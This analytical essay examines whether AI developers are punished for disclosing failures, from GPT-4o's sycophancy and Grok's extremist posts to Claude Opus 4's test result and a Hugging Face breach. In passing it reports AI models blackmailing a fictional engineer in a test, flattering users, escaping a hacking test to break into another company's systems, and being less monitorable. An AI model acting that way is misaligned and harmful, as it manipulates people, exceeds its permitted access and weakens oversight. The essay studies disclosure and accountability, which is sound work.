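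The outcome without disclosure is hard to know, because somebody else might reveal the same facts. If q is the chance of that, then:

> disclosure penalty = loss after disclosing − [q × loss if others reveal it + (1 − q) × loss if it stays hidden]

In a made-up example, bad news does a company 6 units of harm if the company reveals it, 10 if a journalist does, and none if it stays hidden.

| Chance that others reveal it | Expected loss from silence | Disclosure penalty |
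|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | +5.5 |
| 60% | 6 | 0 |
| 95% | 9.5 | −3.5 |

Given the same news and the same public, disclosure harms a company if the secret would have stayed hidden, but is worthwhile if it was likely to come out anyway. The example assumes that bad news does less damage when the company itself reveals it, an idea psychologists have tested in other settings.

### Old news and new admissions

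Users' screenshots and Altman's own remarks had already made the flattery public when OpenAI published its first post. Explaining the cause and the plan to fix it could hardly make the model look worse.

Anthropic was in the opposite position with Claude Opus 4. Nobody outside the company and its testers knew that the model had blackmailed a fictional engineer, and no customer was likely to find out by accident. Outsiders can test a model after its release, but they would have had to think of a similar scenario, and they could not have examined the early versions. The result became public because Anthropic published it, and staying silent would probably have done the company little harm, at least for a while.

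People also already want an explanation when a shipped product fails, as ChatGPT's users did when it started praising everything. A test result can raise a concern that had never occurred to them. Few of Claude's users had wondered whether it might blackmail them before Anthropic published its test results.

The best support for this argument is OpenAI's second post, which mixed old news about the flattery with new admissions about the missing test and the testers' doubts. The new admissions shifted coverage in The Verge and VentureBeat from the model's behavior to the company's conduct. Because the company, the failure and the week were the same, this shift is better evidence than a comparison between two companies. It suggests that a postmortem does a company little harm only to the extent that it repeats what people already know.

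Even the new admissions may have hurt OpenAI less than they seem to have. Employees later described the testers' doubts to the New York Times anyway, so not disclosing them would probably have replaced a bad headline in May with a worse one in November.

### Victims, courts and credit

The best reason to doubt that explaining a shipped failure carries little risk is that such a failure can have victims. If they sue, their lawyers can quote the postmortem for as long as the cases last. OpenAI's legal exposure was still growing more than a year after its two posts. In June 2026, New York issued a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, days after OpenAI filed to go public, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). The states might have asked about sycophancy even without the posts. But a company that writes a frank account in the week of a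 failure cannot know who will read it a year later.

The engineer in the test prompt is fictional and cannot sue, but a published test result can still become evidence later. If the released model did the same thing to a customer, the system card would show that the developer had known of the danger. That is arguably worse for the developer than a postmortem, which shows only what it knew after the failure.

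The developer can also act on a test result before anybody gets hurt. OpenAI got some credit for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra. It got credit for the GPT-4o rollback too, but only after users had spent days with the flattering model.

| Form of punishment | OpenAI's GPT-4o postmortems | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tests | OpenAI's withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile coverage | Harsher in some outlets after the detailed post | Alarming headlines, several without the word "test" | Mostly neutral headlines |
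| Lost users | No sign of a large loss | Angry posts, but no reported cancellations | Some threats to leave, because of the delay |
| Lawsuits | Quotations in at least four cases | No known case | No known case |
| Regulation | Pointed questions from former federal technologists | No known action | A journalist's call for government tests before release |

Anthropic got the worst headlines, but only OpenAI's postmortems ended up in court. Headlines fade quickly and lawsuits can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a company's lawyers might reasonably prefer Anthropic's position. But the plaintiffs have so far made little use of the postmortems' new admissions, so the legal penalty for disclosing is still small compared with the legal cost of the failure itself.

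### How other companies' explanations fared

On 8 July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) described "widespread condemnation" that evening. xAI published its explanation four days later, on 12 July. It apologized "deeply" and said the fault lay in an outdated instruction in the system prompt, not in the language model. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* explains that the instruction had led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI also said it had removed the old code and was publishing the new prompt.

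Critics condemned Grok's July posts before xAI apologized, so the apology probably added little to the criticism. It may not have repaired much either. xAI called the episode an isolated incident, but it had made a similar excuse two months earlier, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations. That time xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). The news site Maginative wrote of the July posts that "this wasn't just a random malfunction". Explaining the failure could have drawn almost no extra criticism even if few people believed the explanation.

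Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem got a much warmer reception. Users had complained for several weeks that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic confirmed two faults on 9 September in an incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), and on 17 September it published a full account of three bugs in the systems that run its models. One of them affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in the worst hour, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Like OpenAI in May, Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had missed what users were reporting.

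Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, was "really glad" to see so much detail, though he thought Anthropic's reputation for reliability had suffered notably. InfoQ quotes Clive Chan, an engineer at OpenAI, congratulating everyone who had worked on the problem and the write-up. A company might fear the opposite response from a rival, though one friendly engineer doesn't prove that rivals never exploit such admissions. As with OpenAI, the sharpest criticism concerned a new detail. Mike Hearn, a commenter on the technology forum Hacker News, noticed from Anthropic's published code that it seemed to have no unit tests (small automatic checks on parts of a program).

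Seven months later, Anthropic had to explain another decline, this time in its programming tool, Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again traced the complaints to three separate changes, but customers were furious. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that some had already canceled their subscriptions. Several accused the company of "gaslighting" them, because it had first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. One security executive welcomed the explanation but called the month-long wait for it "crummy".

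In 2025, the full explanation came 43 days after the earliest fault began, and in 2026 it came after 50 days, so delay alone doesn't explain the difference. What Anthropic said in the meantime also differed. In September 2025 it confirmed the faults publicly before it could explain them fully, whereas in 2026 its explanation contradicted what it had been telling people. Fortune (2026) reported on the scrutiny of Anthropic nine days before the second explanation appeared, so the admission did not start the backlash.

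These reactions also came from different groups. InfoQ quoted engineers, who tend to enjoy a good account of a bug, while Nolan quoted paying customers. Some of those customers were angry about what they saw as hidden price increases, and many suspected that the real cause was a shortage of computing power, a suspicion that OpenAI's revenue chief had encouraged in an internal memo. The memo is the clearest example of a rival using a company's troubles against it, but it was about computing capacity and did not depend on anything Anthropic had admitted in its postmortem.

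### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. The incident is hard to classify as either a shipped failure or a test result, because it happened during testing but had a real victim.

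Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, reacted mildly, saying he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm.

OpenAI published its explanations in stages, as it had in 2025. Fortune (2026) contrasts the seven bullet points OpenAI added to its announcement in late July with the 23 printed pages Hugging Face published alongside them. On 26 August, OpenAI released a 37-page technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In the summary, it called the incident a "warning shot" and acknowledged that one of its teams had seen signs of trouble in late May.

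This time a long report did not satisfy the specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, found it corporate and short of new detail or deep reflection. He could compare it with a better account, a 91-page analysis that two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published the same day and that quoted the models' reasoning. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the models and any samples of code, which Hugging Face had included. In May 2025 nobody else could describe OpenAI's training, so 2,000 words looked generous. OpenAI did get credit for letting outsiders in, with Forlini quoting METR's view that the access it received "sets an excellent precedent".

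The press again focused on a new admission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with OpenAI's disclosure, in its own report, that it had missed or failed to act on alerts.

Governments reacted far more strongly than they had to the GPT-4o posts. In the Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), the state defined the incident partly as what OpenAI had described in its July blog post, and quoted that post in its demands for documents. It also asked for the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing. California's attorney general also issued a subpoena, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

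Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in response to the findings in OpenAI's August report. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he called the company's handling of the test "reckless" and complained that it had redacted many important details. Representative Greg Casar told OpenAI that its answers to an earlier letter were insufficient and revealed "significant security errors".

Of all these cases, this one most clearly shows an explanation bringing consequences of its own. Hawley said he was investigating because of OpenAI's own report. Some of the consequences would have happened anyway. Hugging Face had reported the break-in to law enforcement, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI. But they had not publicly done so when OpenAI came forward, and Alabama could not have subpoenaed a company it hadn't identified.

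Staying quiet also drew criticism. Senator Blumenthal (2026) began his 9 September letter to Altman with messages that OpenAI had not disclosed. Outside researchers had found nearly 20,000 of them from OpenAI's agents on an abandoned German website, and suggested that the company had known about this since June. Blumenthal asked why it had kept quiet. He also called the facts OpenAI had disclosed "chilling", but he could accuse the company of concealment only over the undisclosed messages.

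Blumenthal used a test result in the same letter. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones, meaning that humans would find it harder to follow what it was doing and why. Five of the letter's seven numbered questions concern the incident and its investigation, and two concern this model. In one of those two, Blumenthal asks why OpenAI released it at all. A disclosed test result can therefore attract political attention even if no one has been harmed, especially if the company releases the model anyway and has just had a serious accident.

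### Evidence from outside AI

Lawyers have long advised clients to reveal damaging facts before the other side can, a tactic known as "stealing thunder". In 1993, the psychologist Kipling Williams and colleagues tested the tactic in a mock trial. Jurors found the defendant more credible, and were less likely to convict, when the defense revealed the incriminating evidence than when the prosecution did. Later experiments found similar benefits for politicians, doctors and companies.

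This research usually compares a company revealing its own fault with a journalist revealing it, and it supports the assumption that the company loses less in the first case. It does not show that disclosing a fault is better than never being found out, which is the choice a developer faces with an alarming test result. It also does not apply to the flattery itself, because ChatGPT's users had publicized that before OpenAI wrote about it. The research best fits OpenAI's admissions about the missing test and the testers.

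*Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2025) examines what a confession should contain. In the main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about a politician whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some learned this from an oversight committee and others from the politician. In some versions the politician also explained why he was coming forward or how his team had found the problem. Students rated from 1 to 9 how carefully he had thought about the morality of the case. The average was 4.68 when the committee revealed the donation, 4.93 when he confessed without explanation, and 6.28 when he gave his reasons for coming forward.

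Across this and five further experiments, explaining why or how made the confessor seem more trustworthy and credible, but no more expert. The reception of OpenAI's second post was similar. Willison and Lowe welcomed its openness, while Mowshowitz still condemned the launch decision. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues also warn that such details can backfire, for instance if they reveal that the confessor found the fault by luck because nobody was doing regular safety checks. OpenAI's admission that it had no sycophancy test is close to that example. However, the students were judging an individual they had just read about, not a company whose product they used every day.

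In three experiments, *Softening the blow* (2014) found that companies without a good reputation suffered considerably less damage when they disclosed bad news themselves, but that it made no difference who revealed the news when a company was well regarded. If that holds for AI, a developer known for its openness would gain less from a confession than one people already distrust. xAI's experience with Grok suggests that distrust can also be too deep for an apology to help.

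Stealing thunder also depends on people believing the company's motive. In *Weathering the crisis* (2016), it worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the company was trying to persuade them. This is a particular problem for AI developers, because some people take any warning about a dangerous model as an advertisement for its power. Zhou and Shin, in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, compared six pairs of real crises and concluded that the tactic may not work equally well in every culture, which matters for a chatbot with users worldwide.

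Hospitals provide evidence about lawsuits that experiments with students can't. The University of Michigan's health system began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where it was at fault. *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman et al., 2010) compared the years before and after the change. New claims fell 36%, from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell 65%, from 2.13 to 0.75. Other causes may explain part of the decline, since malpractice claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan and the study had no control group.

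Injured patients, like ChatGPT users in April 2025, often know that something went wrong but not why. But the hospitals spoke to each patient directly and offered money, while OpenAI addressed everyone at once and offered no compensation. Michigan's results are therefore better evidence of what a company could do for the people it has harmed than of what a blog post achieves.

Evidence from product recalls suggests the opposite. Almost all recalls in the United States are formally voluntary, so researchers usually compare companies that act early with those that wait. In *Does a Firm's Product-Recall Strategy Affect Its Financial Value?* (2009), Chen, Ganesan and Liu examined consumer product recalls from 1996 to 2007. They compared each company's share price with what the wider market would have predicted, and found that proactive recalls hurt share prices more than passive ones. They argued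 that investors took prompt action as a sign of large losses to come.

A recall that reveals a danger before most people have encountered it is the nearest equivalent to publishing a worrying test result or withholding a model. Customers may admire the company for it while investors sell their shares. The comparison is loose because a recall requires paying for returns and repairs, while a system card costs almost nothing to publish. OpenAI also had no publicly traded shares in 2025, so it had no public share price that could fall.

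### What would settle the question?

The cases differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of shipping. OpenAI and Anthropic had different reputations in May 2025, and blackmail makes a more vivid story than flattery. The GPT-6.1 Astra case involved the same company as the GPT-4o posts, but it came 17 months later, after the Hugging Face incident had changed how journalists and politicians saw any news about OpenAI's models. The failures also ranged from annoying people to hurting them. Companies choose what to disclose, so the test results they expected to be most damaging may never have become public. That would make the penalty for disclosing test results look smaller than it is.

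No experiment on AI developers seems to have tested this directly. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, says that companies that disclose AI risks get little credit and may invite criticism, because disclosure is not yet normal. If so, the penalty should shrink as more companies do it. According to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), the share of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a material risk in their annual reports rose from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. But these are general warnings to investors, which are far less embarrassing than an account of a specific failure.

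*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) is closer in method, though it is about newspapers that use AI. Its 40 participants read articles with no note about the use of AI, a one-line note or a detailed one. Trust and willingness to subscribe fell only with the detailed note. Readers of OpenAI's longer post reacted differently, but most of those whose reactions are on record were specialists, and they already knew something had gone wrong.

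A survey experiment could remove most of the confounds by inventing a developer and keeping the fault the same throughout. In every version with bad news, the model would applaud someone's decision to stop taking medication. Participants would each read one of six accounts:

| | Company silent, no leak | Company reveals the details | Journalist reveals the details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users met the fault | Users' complaints only | Complaints and a postmortem | Complaints and a leaked account |
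| Only tests found it | No bad news | A published test result | A leaked test result |

Participants would say how much they trusted the company, whether they would use its product and whether they thought the government should investigate. In each row, the disclosure penalty when nothing leaks is the difference between the first and second columns. Comparing the penalties in the two rows would answer the question directly, and the third column would show how much a company risks by hoping nobody finds out.

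The experiment would need to be large, because it looks for a difference between two differences. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations, which is conventionally a small effect, it would need:

> people per version ≈ 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ 0.2² = 784

For six versions, that is about 4,700 people. By comparison, *Should the shady steal thunder?* divided 273 Dutch participants among eight versions, or about 34 in each. The experiment varied who revealed a crisis, the company's earlier reputation and the type of harm.

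Researchers could add versions in which the company withdraws or withholds the model, to see how much of the credit for GPT-6.1 Astra came from the decision and how much from the disclosure. *How to maximize the effectiveness of stealing thunder in crisis communication* (2021) describes an experiment that varied a company's follow-up actions in a similar way. To study lawsuits, which a survey could not measure, researchers would have to follow real postmortems and system cards for several years and record which passages lawyers and regulators quoted, and whether they could have learned the same facts elsewhere.
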